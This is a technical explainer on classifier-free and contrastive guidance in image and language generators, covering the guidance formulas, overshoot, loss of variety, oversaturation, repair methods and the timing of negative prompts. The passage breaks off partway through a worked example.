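# Reliability and failure modes of contrastive guidance toward or away from described behaviours

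## How guidance by contrast works and what can go wrong

Contrastive guidance steers a generative model, an AI model that produces text or images, during generation. The model makes two predictions for the same next step, for instance one with a written description of a behaviour in its input and one without. The two predictions can also come from two different models. A program takes the difference between them, multiplies it by a chosen number and adds the result back. A positive number pushes the output toward the described behaviour, and a negative number pushes it away. Guidance doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so an operator can turn it on or off, or reverse it, from one request to the next.

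The best-known version is classifier-free guidance (CFG), in which one model runs both with and without a prompt. Image generators use it routinely, but few operators of large language models have adopted it, according to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026). Safety researchers have tried contrast in both settings, to make text less toxic, keep nudity out of pictures, change how readily a chatbot refuses, and draw out bad behaviour for auditors to examine. Contrast is appealing because anyone who can describe a behaviour in a sentence can push against it without collecting training data. However, the difference between the two predictions usually contains more than the described behaviour, and multiplying that difference amplifies all of it.

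### Where the two predictions come from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The program raises e to the power of each logit to get that token's weight, then divides each weight by the total to get probabilities that add up to 1. It draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Adding a fixed amount to a token's logit therefore multiplies its weight by a fixed factor (adding 0.69 doubles it). Since the probabilities must still add up to 1, raising one token's probability lowers the probability of others.

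Most image generators work by diffusion. In training, engineers mix random noise into real pictures, and a network learns to predict the noise. Generation runs the process backwards. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) describes starting from pure noise, predicting the noise, removing a little of it, and repeating until a clean picture remains, which took 250 steps in most of its runs. Flipping the sign of the predicted noise and rescaling it gives the diffusion score, the direction in which to move the noisy image to make it more probable. If the network also receives a label or a caption, the score points toward images that are more probable given that label or caption. Diffusion scores are very different from logits, but both are lists of numbers, so we can subtract one score from another just as we can subtract one set of logits from another.

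### From classifier guidance to classifier-free guidance

Nearly every method of this kind is a variant of one line:

guided = baseline + strength × (conditioned − baseline)

At strength 0 the formula returns the baseline, and at strength 1 it returns the conditioned prediction, which is what ordinary prompting gives. Values in between blend the two. Above 1 the formula goes past the conditioned prediction, and below 0 it moves away from the baseline in the opposite direction. People use the method in these two ranges, where the result is a prediction that the model did not make under either input.

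Guidance scales above 1 were in use before CFG. Dhariwal and Nichol trained a separate classifier to recognise labels in noisy images. At every denoising step, they nudged the picture in the direction that raised the classifier's probability for the label they wanted. By Bayes' rule, a scale of 1 should be enough. But when they used a generator that took no labels, the classifier gave the finished pictures at that scale only about a 50% probability of matching the intended label, and the pictures did not look like what they were meant to show. At scale 10, pictures meant to show Pembroke Welsh corgis did look like corgis.

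Multiplying the nudge by 10 has the same effect as raising the classifier's probability to the tenth power. This concentrates the output on samples to which the classifier assigns the highest probability, which reduces variety. On a generator that already took labels, increasing guidance from none to scale 10 raised precision (the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones) from 0.69 to 0.88, but lowered recall (the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones) from 0.63 to 0.32.

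Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, wanted the same effect without the classifier, partly because the classifier has to be trained on noisy images and an off-the-shelf one will not work. They also suspected that the good scores might show only that the images fooled classifiers. Following a classifier's gradient is how one builds an adversarial attack, an input made to fool a classifier, and the usual measures of image quality rely on image classifiers.

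Their replacement was to train a single network and blank out the label at random (10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well, 50% worse), so that the same network could predict with the label and without it. Bayes' rule makes the probability of a label given an image proportional to the probability of the image given the label, divided by the probability of the image. In terms of scores that ratio becomes a difference, conditioned minus unconditioned, and the difference can stand in for the classifier. They wrote

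guided = (1 + w) × conditioned − w × unconditioned

which is the line above with strength 1 + w. The price is two runs of the network at each step in place of one. Ho and Salimans add that for real networks the difference is in general not the gradient of any classifier, so Bayes' rule motivates the formula without guaranteeing what it does. They also point out that it lowers the image's probability without the label while raising its probability with the label. Even guidance *toward* something has a subtraction inside it.

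Carrying this over to text took little work. A diffusion model needs the special training with blanked labels, whereas a language model can simply run without the prompt at the front, as Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*. They applied the formula to logits, with a strength they call γ. Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, use the same formula with a strength α and write it in probabilities. A token's guided probability is proportional to

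P(with description)^α × P(without description)^(1 − α)

and negative values of α push away from the description.

### Two ways of pushing away

Image generators handle negation in a prompt badly. According to *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024), if you ask Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for a gentleman of the 1800s without a moustache, a moustache is almost certain to appear. A negative prompt lists "a moustache" separately from the request, and the guidance calculation steers the image away from it.

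There are two forms of that arithmetic, and papers use the name "negative prompting" for both. One subtracts the unwanted condition from a neutral baseline:

guided = neutral − λ × (unwanted − neutral)

Users usually want to guide toward something as well as away from something. *ContrastiveCFG* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula neutral + γ × (wanted − unwanted). *Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the prediction for the user's prompt and subtracts λ × (unwanted − neutral), so λ = 0 leaves that prediction unchanged.

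The other form has no neutral prediction in it. The unwanted condition takes the baseline's place:

guided = unwanted + s × (wanted − unwanted)

Users of image generators found by experiment that text typed in place of the usual empty prompt steers the picture away from that text. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) credits this observation to a 2023 write-up by Woolf, and *VSF* (2025) calls the technique the common implementation. Sanchez and colleagues do the same with chatbots, using the default system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message) as the baseline.

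With a wanted prompt present, both forms can contain the same push, s × (wanted − unwanted), and then differ only in the baseline they add it to. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024) shows that this difference matters when the wanted and unwanted predictions coincide. The push is then zero, so the form with the swapped baseline returns the unwanted prediction, which the user meant to avoid, while the form with the neutral baseline returns a neutral prediction. The swapped form also multiplies out to s × wanted − (s − 1) × unwanted, so the negative prompt has no effect at s = 1, and at s = 3 the formula subtracts twice the unwanted prediction. The single number s therefore sets both how closely the output follows the prompt and how strongly it avoids the negative prompt.

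Reversing the sign also causes a problem whatever the baseline. Koulischer and colleagues describe ordinary guidance as an attraction that strengthens with distance from the target. That is sensible when moving toward something, but with the sign reversed, the strongest push falls on images unrelated to the unwanted content, which need no push. Pushing away divides by the probability of the unwanted condition, so the result becomes very large when that probability is close to zero. Chang and colleagues attribute the poor quality of negatively guided images to this effect, which makes sampling drift into regions where real images rarely occur.

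The papers also put zero in different places, which makes their strengths easy to misread. The table gives the values for a single description.

| Source | Symbol | Description has no effect | Ordinary prompting | Pushes away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Salimans | w | −1 | 0 | below −1 |
| Sanchez and colleagues | γ | 0 | 1 | below 0, or by swapping the baseline |
| Pei and colleagues | α | 0 | 1 | below 0 |
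| Koulischer and colleagues, negative form | λ | 0 | −1 | above 0 |

### Four tokens, worked through

In an invented example, a language model has only four possible next tokens: "kind", "rude", "the" and a nonsense token. The description is of rude text, and the aim is to steer the model away from it using the PREADD formula.

| Next token | Without description | With description | Guided, α = −1 | Guided, α = −5 |
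|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kind" | 40% | 10% | 78% | 97.5% |
| "rude" | 30% | 60% | 7.3% | 0.002% |
| "the" | 29.99% | 29.999% | 14.6% | 0.07% |
| nonsense | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.05% | 2.4% |

At α = −1, each token's weight is its baseline probability times the ratio of the first column to the second. "Kind" gets 0.40 × 4 = 1.6, "rude" gets 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15, "the" stays at about 0.30 and the nonsense token gets 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001. Dividing each weight by their sum, about 2.05, gives the percentages. The result is reasonable because "rude" has lost three quarters of its probability and the nonsense token is still negligible, although "the" has already lost half of its probability.

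At α = −5, each ratio is raised to the fifth power, so "kind" has a weight of about 410 out of a total of about 420. This result shows three named failure modes.

*Overshoot* is going past what is typical of the target into exaggeration. In the example here, the guided model chooses "kind" 97.5% of the time, more often than the word would appear in text that is merely not rude. Overshoot also happens with continuous quantities. If the baseline and the target are bell curves of equal width, strength 3 puts the centre of the output three times as far from the baseline as the target is. Overshoot tends to come with variance shrinkage, a loss of variety among outputs, as in the first example, where "kind" has nearly all the probability.

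*Lost fluency* comes from the nonsense token. Its probability happened to be ten times lower under the description, a difference of only 0.009 percentage points that has nothing to do with manners. But the formula uses ratios, and this one is the largest in the table. By α = −10, nonsense would be the most likely token, at about 70%. Even at 2.4%, the risk accumulates because the model samples a new token at every step. If every step resembled this one, a 32-token continuation would have a better than even chance of containing nonsense. A plausibility cut-off would fix this problem by removing tokens the unguided model finds very unlikely before the guidance acts.

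It would not help with "the", whose probability has fallen from 30% to 0.07%. This is *unintended suppression*, a fall in the probability of content that the description did not name. Pei and colleagues expect their method to leave unrelated tokens such as "the" largely unchanged. The weight of "the" does stay at about 0.30 in every column, but its probability falls because the total weight has grown from 1 to 420. How much this matters in practice depends on the step. Where the description barely changes the probability of any likely token, the total hardly changes and neither does the probability of "the". A word that isn't rude but often appears in rude text would be suppressed more. If the description doubled its probability, the formula would treat it just as it treats "rude".

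The second setting is deliberately extreme. Pei and colleagues used α = −1 for their toxicity and bias tests, and they report that magnitudes above 2.5 tend to produce degenerate text because the logits of nonsensical tokens can rise sharply. They saw this mostly when guiding toward a description, so the risk is not limited to negative guidance.

Guidance can also fail at low strength, because the difference between the two predictions may point the wrong way. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, studied CFG in masked diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps. They tested one such model at w = 2 on 13 kinds of task with checkable requirements, using 200 prompts for each. Every kind of task included some prompts that succeeded without guidance, some that needed it, some that failed either way and some that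 guidance harmed.

Their derivation explains the last group. To a first approximation, one guided step changes the chance of eventual success in proportion to the covariance between the logit difference and the success rates of the possible next states. Guidance therefore helps when it favours continuations that tend to succeed, does nothing when the logit difference is unrelated to success, and hurts when it favours continuations that tend to fail. As a result, a single fixed strength suits some prompts and not others. Choi and colleagues find the same with negative guidance for images, where a fixed strength can distort harmless details when the unwanted content is absent and still be too weak against a determined attacker.

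### How researchers measure the damage

Four measures turn up repeatedly in this literature, and all of them are proxies.

- Perplexity is how surprising a text is to a language model, and a higher value usually means less fluent text. It also depends on how a program draws its tokens: Pei and colleagues attribute a rival method's much lower perplexity to its sampling rule.
- FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) is the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, as represented inside an image-recognition network. Lower is better. Unrealistic images and a lack of variety both raise it, so in Dhariwal and Nichol's tests it was best at a middling strength.
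- CLIP score is how closely an image matches its caption according to CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in a shared space. Choi and colleagues compute it, along with FID, on harmless captions, where any loss is collateral damage.
- A toxicity score is an automatic classifier's rating of how toxic a text is, most often from Perspective API, a service by Google's Jigsaw unit. Pei and colleagues use it and warn that it may be biased against African-American English and may miss some kinds of harm.

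## Image generators at high guidance strength

At strength 1, where guidance adds nothing to the prompt's own effect, image generators tend to make varied but fuzzy pictures that follow the prompt loosely. Raising the strength makes the pictures sharper and closer to the prompt. Past a certain point, colours turn garish, compositions become simpler, deformities appear, and pictures generated from different random noise start to look alike. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) describes the end state as a handful of "template images" per prompt. In *Stage-Wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025), strong guidance with a prompt for a clean bathroom produced mostly rooms with large windows and cool colours.

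In *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, Jiang and Ma (2026) measured the progression on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 1,000 captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs.

| Strength | CLIP score | FID | Colour saturation | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.15 | 74.4 | 0.212 | 6.54 |
| 7 | 31.29 | 67.7 | 0.258 | 5.40 |
| 11 | 31.38 | 68.7 | 0.317 | 5.18 |
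| 15 | 31.29 | 71.6 | 0.379 | 5.27 |
| 19 | 31.01 | 74.9 | 0.430 | 5.43 |
| 23 | 30.64 | 82.3 | 0.469 | 5.67 |

FID is best at a guidance strength of 7, and the match to the caption is best at 11. Saturation rises throughout, and between 11 and 15 it passes the 0.33 that Jiang and Ma measured on real photographs. The last column is roughly the number of distinct pictures among 16 made from one prompt. It falls, then shows a spurious rise that Jiang and Ma attribute to distortions and artefacts, which make ruined pictures differ from one another.

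They used only eight denoising steps, and strong guidance does more damage when there are fewer steps. At strength 9, Jin and colleagues found that going from 5 steps to 20 raised the score on ImageReward, a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer, from −1.14 to 0.82. Saturation fell only from 0.59 to 0.48, so extra steps repair much of the general damage but do little to reduce oversaturation.

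### Overshoot and shrinkage in one dimension

Suppose a single number describes an image. All images follow the bell curve N(0, 4), with mean 0 and variance 4, and the images that fit the prompt follow N(1, 1). On paper, guidance at strength s aims at a distribution proportional to

(wanted)^s × (all)^(1 − s)

which is the formula PREADD applies to tokens. When both curves are bell curves the result is one too, and it is easy to compute, because the exponents simply multiply the inverse variances:

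1 / variance = s × 1 + (1 − s) × ¼ = 0.25 + 0.75s

mean = s × variance

Strength 3 gives a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.4, and strength 7.5 gives a mean of about 1.28 and a variance of about 0.17. As the strength increases further, the mean stays below 1.33 while the variance shrinks toward zero. Overshoot is therefore a smaller problem than lost spread in this example. At strength 7.5, the centre has moved by about a quarter of the wanted curve's standard deviation, but the output has lost more than half of its spread.

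### Why the sampler misses even that target

A real sampler does not draw from this distribution either, although Zhao and Schwing (2026) note in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance from a Classifier-Centric Perspective* that many people believe it does. The formula describes clean images, but at nearly every step the generator combines two predictions about noisy ones. The result differs depending on whether noise is added before or after taking powers.

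In the example, adding noise of variance 5 turns the two curves into N(0, 9) and N(1, 6). Combining their scores at strength 3 gives the score of a bell curve with mean 1.8 and variance 3.6. A sampler heading for the paper target would instead follow a curve with mean 1.2 and variance 5.4 at this noise level. With much heavier noise, the two curves are almost equally wide, and the combined curve centres near 3. The early steps therefore steer toward 3 and the later ones toward 1.2, so the sample ends up somewhere between.

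Where exactly depends on the sampler, as Bradley and Nakkiran showed in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024). They compared DDPM, which adds a little fresh noise at every step, with DDIM, which is deterministic. Without guidance the two produce the same distribution. With guidance they do not, and in a case that Bradley and Nakkiran could solve exactly, both came out narrower than the paper target. Solving the same equations for the example here gives these values:

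| Strength | On paper | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | mean 1.20, variance 0.40 | mean 1.31, variance 0.27 | mean 1.50, variance 0.06 |
| 7.5 | mean 1.28, variance 0.17 | mean 1.33, variance 0.10 | mean 1.44, variance 0.0001 |

At a guidance strength of 7.5, the deterministic sampler returns practically the same image every time. Readers can therefore infer little about how much variety to expect from the guidance strength unless they also know the sampler.

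Jiang and Ma derived the general distribution that deterministic guided sampling produces. It is the theoretical target multiplied by a penalty that grows with s(s − 1), where s is the guidance strength, and with how strongly the two predictions disagreed along the path to each image. They checked the formula on ten points spaced around a circle, where the condition made four neighbouring points twice as likely as the other six. Under the theoretical target, those four stay equally likely at any strength. In the simulation, the rarest of the four appeared two thirds as often as the most common at strength 3 and a tenth as often at strength 9, though it fitted the condition equally well.

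All these calculations assume perfect predictions, which would make guidance unnecessary because strength 1 already samples the wanted images correctly. Guidance presumably helps by correcting the network's errors. Zhao and Schwing propose that it pushes the sampling path away from decision boundaries, the regions where images for different labels mix and where networks learn the distinction badly. They saw this directly in one-dimensional simulations. For real images, they trained an extra step that moves finished samples toward their nearest real neighbours, mainly near the boundaries, and quality improved. This supports the proposal only indirectly, because pulling samples toward real images might improve them for other reasons. If the proposal is right, overshoot is partly a side effect of avoiding regions the network handles poorly, and a better-trained network should need less guidance.

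### Do high dimensions remove the distortion?

A real image has thousands of dimensions, one for each number it consists of. Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2026) prove in *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance* that the distortion disappears in high enough dimensions. Their proof assumes exact scores and data made of two equally common bell-shaped clusters, one per label, whose separation grows with the square root of the number of dimensions.

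Early in generation, noise hides which cluster the sample will join, and guidance pushes it toward the wanted one. Once the sample clearly belongs there, the prediction without the label agrees with the prediction with it. Their difference is then zero, and multiplying zero by any strength changes nothing. The remaining steps pull the sample back to where it would have gone unguided. In low dimensions that correction is incomplete and leaves a relative overshoot of order 1/√d. In simulations with 200 dimensions the spread of the output stayed at 1.00 even at strength 21. With 5 dimensions it fell to 0.85 at strength 2.5 and to 0.83 at strength 21. (The paper counts from ordinary prompting, so its own figures are 1.5 and 20.)

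Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on a compressed image of 16,384 numbers, so 1/√d is below 1%. Under the theory, users should barely notice the effect, but they do notice it, so at least one of the assumptions must fail for real generators. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues point to the assumption that the scores are exact, and add that their theory cannot explain why guidance helps in practice.

Ventura, Achilli and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Distortions in High-Dimensional Guided Diffusion Models*, keep the exact scores and the bell-shaped clusters but change the number of labels. Using methods from statistical physics, they place many clusters at random and let both the number of clusters and the dimension d grow. If the number of clusters grows more slowly than exponentially with d, the distortion vanishes as before. If it grows as e^(βd) for some fixed β, overshoot and shrinkage persist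 however large d becomes. This is because guidance stops acting only when the sample is distinguishable from every other cluster, which happens late or never when there are exponentially many. They also show that when labels vary continuously, as in the one-dimensional example above, guidance always pushes the mean outward and narrows the spread, whatever the dimension. They conclude that the distortion is caused by overlap between labels, not by low dimension as such.

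Ventura and colleagues argue that text prompts resemble the exponential case, because ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, covers about a thousand concepts and a typical prompt combines three to five. A thousand concepts taken five at a time give at most 10^15 prompts, or about e^35. That number is large, but its exponent is small relative to the dimension. Dividing 35 by 16,384 dimensions gives a β of about 0.002, and their theory predicts weak distortion when β is small. Counting adjectives, styles and word order could raise the estimate, as could assuming that pictures vary in far fewer than 16,384 independent ways, but nobody has measured either.

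The overlap argument is more convincing. "A dog on a beach" and "a dog by the sea" describe many of the same pictures, but both theories of separated clusters assume that no two labels share any. Open-ended prompting looks closer to the continuous case, where extra dimensions do not help. Ventura and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 prompts and 20 pictures for each. As guidance strength rose, the average picture moved away from the unguided average and the pictures varied less, which fits the continuous case.

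Generators that accept only ImageNet's thousand labels also lose variety, so overlapping prompts cannot be the whole explanation. Both theories model the images for each label as a single bell curve, but a label such as "castle" covers several quite different kinds of picture.

### When in the process the damage happens

Jin and colleagues allow each label several clusters and find that guidance acts differently at three stages.

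1. Under heavy early noise the clusters are indistinguishable, and guidance pulls every sample toward the label's average picture multiplied by the strength. This is the same outward pull that centred on 3 in the example.
2. As the noise clears, each sample settles into a cluster. Guidance speeds this up without changing which starting points lead to which cluster. The early pull, however, has already carried most samples into the territory of the largest one, so rarer kinds of picture disappear.
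3. Near the end, guidance squeezes the samples within each cluster together and erases small differences.

They tested the first and last of these on real generators. The generated bathrooms varied when guidance was weak early and strong late, but not when the order was reversed. To test the late stage, they copied one half-finished picture, made small random changes to each copy and completed them. The mean squared difference between the results was 0.0025 with strong late guidance, compared with 0.0103 with weak guidance throughout.

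Guiding only in the middle steps should avoid harm that comes early and late. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had already tried this, searching for the best interval. With ordinary guidance, their largest generator, EDM2-XXL, held the record FID on ImageNet at 1.81. Guiding in only 6 of the 32 steps lowered FID to 1.40, using a strength of 2.0 instead of the 1.2 that was best for ordinary guidance. On another generator, FID fell from 3.04 to 2.40. Most of the gain came from recall, with little change in precision. On Stable Diffusion XL, a larger text-driven model, raising the strength inside the interval sharpened details without changing the composition or palette. The method also saves computation, since steps without guidance need only one prediction.

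Interval guidance needs tuning, because the best interval differs between generators and even between two measures of quality on the same generator. Studies also disagree about how well it controls colour. In Jin and colleagues' tests, raising the strength from 3 to 9 barely changed saturation under interval guidance (0.17 to 0.19) but raised it from 0.28 to 0.57 under constant guidance. In Jiang and Ma's tests, interval guidance did no better than constant guidance. Its saturation reached 0.46 at strength 23, and its FID was much worse (110.9 against 82.3). Part of the reason is that Jiang and Ma kept total guidance equal across methods, so a nominal strength of 23 became almost 38 inside the interval. Limiting the interval seems to work largely by reducing total guidance, and it does not make an extreme strength safe.

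Schedules that raise and lower guidance smoothly help somewhat more. With the schedule Jiang and Ma derived from their formula, saturation at strength 23 was 0.33, the same as in real photographs, and FID was 74.5. Variety still fell, from 6.81 at strength 3 to 5.24 at strength 23. Jin and colleagues' schedule raised ImageReward at strength 9 from 0.22 to 0.93. But Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had tried smooth curves on ImageNet and found no gain over switching guidance on and off, so the advantage may depend on the generator or on using few steps.

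According to Ventura and colleagues, no schedule that stays above strength 1 can avoid shrinkage. Their schedule starts high and drops below 1 for the last 50–70% of the steps. They call this a negative-guidance window, but their scale puts ordinary prompting at 0 rather than 1, so the strength in the window is between 0 and 1 and doesn't push away from the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the schedule produced more varied images than unguided sampling and matched the prompt about as well as standard schedules. They present this as a demonstration and leave systematic evaluation to later work.

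### Where the saturated colour comes from

Timing explains the loss of variety better than it explains the colours. In *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2025) look instead at the direction of the guidance. At every step, they convert the network's output into an estimate of the finished picture, once with the prompt and once without. The difference between the two estimates has a parallel part, which is proportional to the prompted estimate, and an orthogonal part, which is at right angles to it. Adding the orthogonal part changes what the picture contains, while adding the parallel part multiplies every value in the picture by the same number above 1. This drives values toward their extremes, much like turning up the contrast on a screen.

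In their sample images, guidance with only the parallel part left quality roughly the same as without guidance and raised saturation. Guidance with only the orthogonal part improved quality without the excess saturation. Their method, adaptive projected guidance (APG), shrinks or removes the parallel part. It also caps the length of the difference at each step and subtracts a fraction of earlier steps' differences. The extra arithmetic takes under half a millisecond, compared with 130 milliseconds for one run of Stable Diffusion XL's network.

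| Generator and strength | FID, ordinary → APG | Recall | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, 4 | 10.42 → 6.49 | 0.48 → 0.62 | 0.46 → 0.33 |
| EDM2-XXL, 2 | 8.65 → 4.94 | 0.57 → 0.67 | 0.37 → 0.31 |
| DiT-XL/2, 4 | 19.14 → 9.34 | 0.35 → 0.56 | 0.37 → 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 10 | 27.53 → 22.21 | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0.36 → 0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, 15 | 26.29 → 25.35 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.28 → 0.18 |

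Precision changed by at most 0.03. The first three generators take ImageNet labels as input, and the last two take text. On Stable Diffusion XL, colours improved a great deal but variety hardly improved.

Sadat and colleagues also removed the components one at a time on EDM2-S. Without the projection, saturation rose from 0.33 to 0.37, compared with 0.46 under ordinary guidance. Without the cap, saturation rose only to 0.34, but FID worsened to 7.93 and recall fell to 0.56. The parallel part therefore matters most for colour, as they say, but capping the length of the difference also prevents much of the excess saturation and accounts for more of the gain in variety than the projection does.

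Other groups have found smaller benefits. Using 10 steps, Jin and colleagues measured a saturation of 0.576 for APG at strength 9 and 0.574 for ordinary guidance, but APG improved ImageReward from 0.22 to 0.43. Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, used 20 steps on Stable Diffusion XL at strength 15 and found that APG reduced saturation from 0.39 to 0.36, whereas Sadat and colleagues had measured a drop from 0.28 to 0.18. Both groups were testing APG alongside methods of their own, and its settings may not carry over to other generators and step counts, so an operator can't assume that the published numbers will transfer.

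Song and Lai trace oversaturation to the low frequencies, which carry smooth areas of colour and overall layout. When they deleted the high frequencies, which carry edges and texture, from both predictions, the pictures lost detail but stayed oversaturated. They then split the low-frequency signal by how much each area changed between steps. Deleting the areas that changed little removed the oversaturation, while deleting those that changed a lot did not, and sometimes ruined the picture. They attribute this to accumulation. A region nudged slightly in the same direction at every step drifts to an extreme once guidance multiplies each nudge, whereas nudges of +0.3 and −0.2 largely cancel.

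Song and Lai's accumulation account is compatible with the one from Sadat and colleagues, since multiplying a picture by a number above 1 at every step also pushes each value repeatedly in one direction. However, there is less evidence for the accumulation account. It rests on a few sample pictures, and Song and Lai call it a possible root cause.

Song and Lai's repair halves the weight of low frequencies, the slowly changing areas, in the guidance difference. On Stable Diffusion XL at strength 15, it lowered FID from 112.7 to 94.2, compared with 105.8 for APG. Saturation was 0.37, slightly above APG's 0.36. At strength 5, where there is little to repair, it made FID on Stable Diffusion 2.1 slightly worse (38.7 against 37.5). Song and Lai acknowledge that low frequencies also carry information the generator needs to remove noise, and that their method may weaken it.

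### Repairs compared on labels and on text

Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues compared several of these repairs with their own, power-law guidance, and with CADS, an earlier method that adds noise to the prompt's internal representation and gradually removes the noise. Power-law guidance multiplies the difference by its own length raised to a power, usually 0.9. This gives less weight to small differences, which are the least reliable.

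| Method | ImageNet labels: FID, recall | Text prompts: FID, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 2.29, 0.582 | 8.58, 0.569 |
| Limited interval | 1.87, 0.598 | 8.58, 0.553 |
| APG | 2.13, 0.640 | 8.49, 0.571 |
| CADS | 1.60, 0.619 | 8.32, 0.559 |
| Power-law | 1.93, 0.631 | 8.11, 0.553 |

With labels, every repair improved both FID and recall. With text prompts, FID improved by at most about 5%, and every repair except APG lowered recall. On a second text-driven generator, all four repairs raised recall, by between 0.008 and 0.037. Variety therefore seems harder to recover for free-form prompts than for a fixed list of labels, which is to be expected if overlap between prompts is part of the cause.

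No single method in these tests both increases variety and prevents oversaturation. Sadat and colleagues report that interval guidance and CADS still oversaturate images at high guidance strengths, and that adding APG to either one gives varied images without oversaturation.

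## Negative prompts in image generators

A negative prompt works by subtraction, so it can remove an object only when and where the generator is drawing it. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* examines this timing in Stable Diffusion 2, using 30 denoising steps and the swapped-baseline form of negative prompting.

### When a negative prompt takes effect

At each step, the generator computes attention weights, which determine how much each patch of the picture draws on each word of the prompt. Plotting the weights for one word over the picture shows where that word has an effect. When the researchers put "glasses" in the wanted prompt for a picture of a woman, the word's weights settled on her face within the first four steps. When they put it in the negative prompt, the weights did not reach her face until the eighth step.

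The delay arises because the network makes its two predictions separately and the program combines them only afterwards. The run with the negative prompt receives no mention of a woman, so the network has no information about where glasses would go until a face emerges from the noise.

The researchers then took ten pairs of prompts, with ten random seeds each, and divided the attention on the negative word by the attention on the most closely related word in the positive prompt ("glasses" by "woman", for example). For nouns, this ratio starts near 1, peaks around step 5 and falls as the object disappears. For adjectives, it starts below 1 and levels off around step 10, because the object has to form before the adjective can apply to it, as with "rusty" and a coin.

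Attention weights are only indirect evidence of influence. A more direct experiment varied the step at which the negative prompt began and counted how many steps it then took to remove the object. For one pair of prompts, a negative prompt that began at step 1 took about ten steps, and one that began at step 6 took only about four. A negative prompt that began after step 11 never removed the object, probably because the shapes in the picture were already fixed.

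The researchers explain removal as neutralisation. Once both predictions contain a potted plant in the same place, subtracting one from the other cancels the plant. In one picture where this worked, attention to the negative prompt reached the plant's location between steps 4 and 7. In another where it failed, attention reached it at step 8, when the plant was almost complete, so the subtraction changed only fine details. The explanation fits the timing experiment, but the researchers directly compared only two successes and two failures.

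Their remedy is to apply the negative prompt only in steps 5 to 15. They tested it on 1,000 prompts from each of six caption collections, with five seeds per prompt, and asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, whether the object was gone. A negative prompt applied at every step removed the object from 63% of pictures, and the restricted version removed it from 54%. (The paper's caption swaps these two figures, but the ratio it reports fits only this order.) In 83% of comparisons, GPT-4V judged the restricted version's picture closer to the original. Human judges counted more removals, 80% and 65% respectively, but saw the same trade-off. The restricted version preserves the rest of the picture better but removes the object between a seventh and a fifth less often.

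The best window may not carry over to other generators. Zheng and Maleki (2025) applied the idea to voice cloning in *Selective Classifier-Free Guidance for Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*. They used ordinary guidance in the early steps, when the words take shape, and later guided only toward the speaker's voice. With one speech model, this brought English speech slightly closer to the target voice (a similarity of 0.690 compared with 0.679) without increasing word errors. On Mandarin, the same model gained almost nothing and made slightly more errors.

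### Objects that appear because of a negative prompt

A negative prompt applied only at the very beginning of generation can produce the object it names. In one example from *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, the generator drew a person without glasses when it had no negative prompt. When "glasses" was the negative prompt for the first three steps only, the finished picture had glasses. The researchers call this reverse activation.

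The inducing effect occurs when subtracting a negative prompt from an empty area introduces the object the prompt names. Subtracting the pattern of a tower from a plain sky leaves a tower-shaped mark, much as adding the pattern would. The network has learned to turn such marks into recognisable things, so its prediction for the wanted prompt begins to contain a tower, although that prompt doesn't mention one. The subtraction keeps cancelling the tower while the negative prompt is active, but the tower can appear once the program withdraws the negative prompt.

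The momentum effect is meant to explain why the tower then continues to form. Predictions at consecutive steps point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 99.5% over the first 25 steps (100% would mean the same direction). A tendency toward the tower should therefore persist after its cause is gone.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. The researchers illustrate reverse activation with two examples and do not say how often it happens. They tested the inducing effect on five pairs of prompts with ten seeds each, and found that applying the negative prompt made the wanted prompt's prediction point further in the direction of the negative prompt's prediction. This measure is indirect because both predictions consist mostly of the same noise. The momentum figure is even weaker evidence, because consecutive steps work on pictures that contain nearly the same noise,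 so their predictions would be similar whether or not an object was emerging.

If the explanation is right, the main risk comes from schedules that switch the negative prompt off early. Applying it at every step, as is usual, maintains the cancellation, but the early steps can still distort the layout. The researchers suspect that this distortion is why ordinary negative prompting changes backgrounds so much.

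### A push that grows with distance

Choosing the right steps does not cure the flaw that Koulischer and colleagues found in constant negative guidance, which pushes hardest far from the unwanted concept. The bell curves from the previous section show how badly this can go. All images follow N(0, 4) as before, but N(1, 1) now describes the images to avoid. Subtracting from the neutral baseline at strength λ aims at a distribution proportional to

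(all)^(1 + λ) / (unwanted)^λ

The exponents again multiply the inverse variances, except that one of them is now negative:

1 / variance = (1 + λ) × ¼ − λ × 1 = ¼ − ¾λ

mean = −λ × variance

| λ | Mean | Variance |
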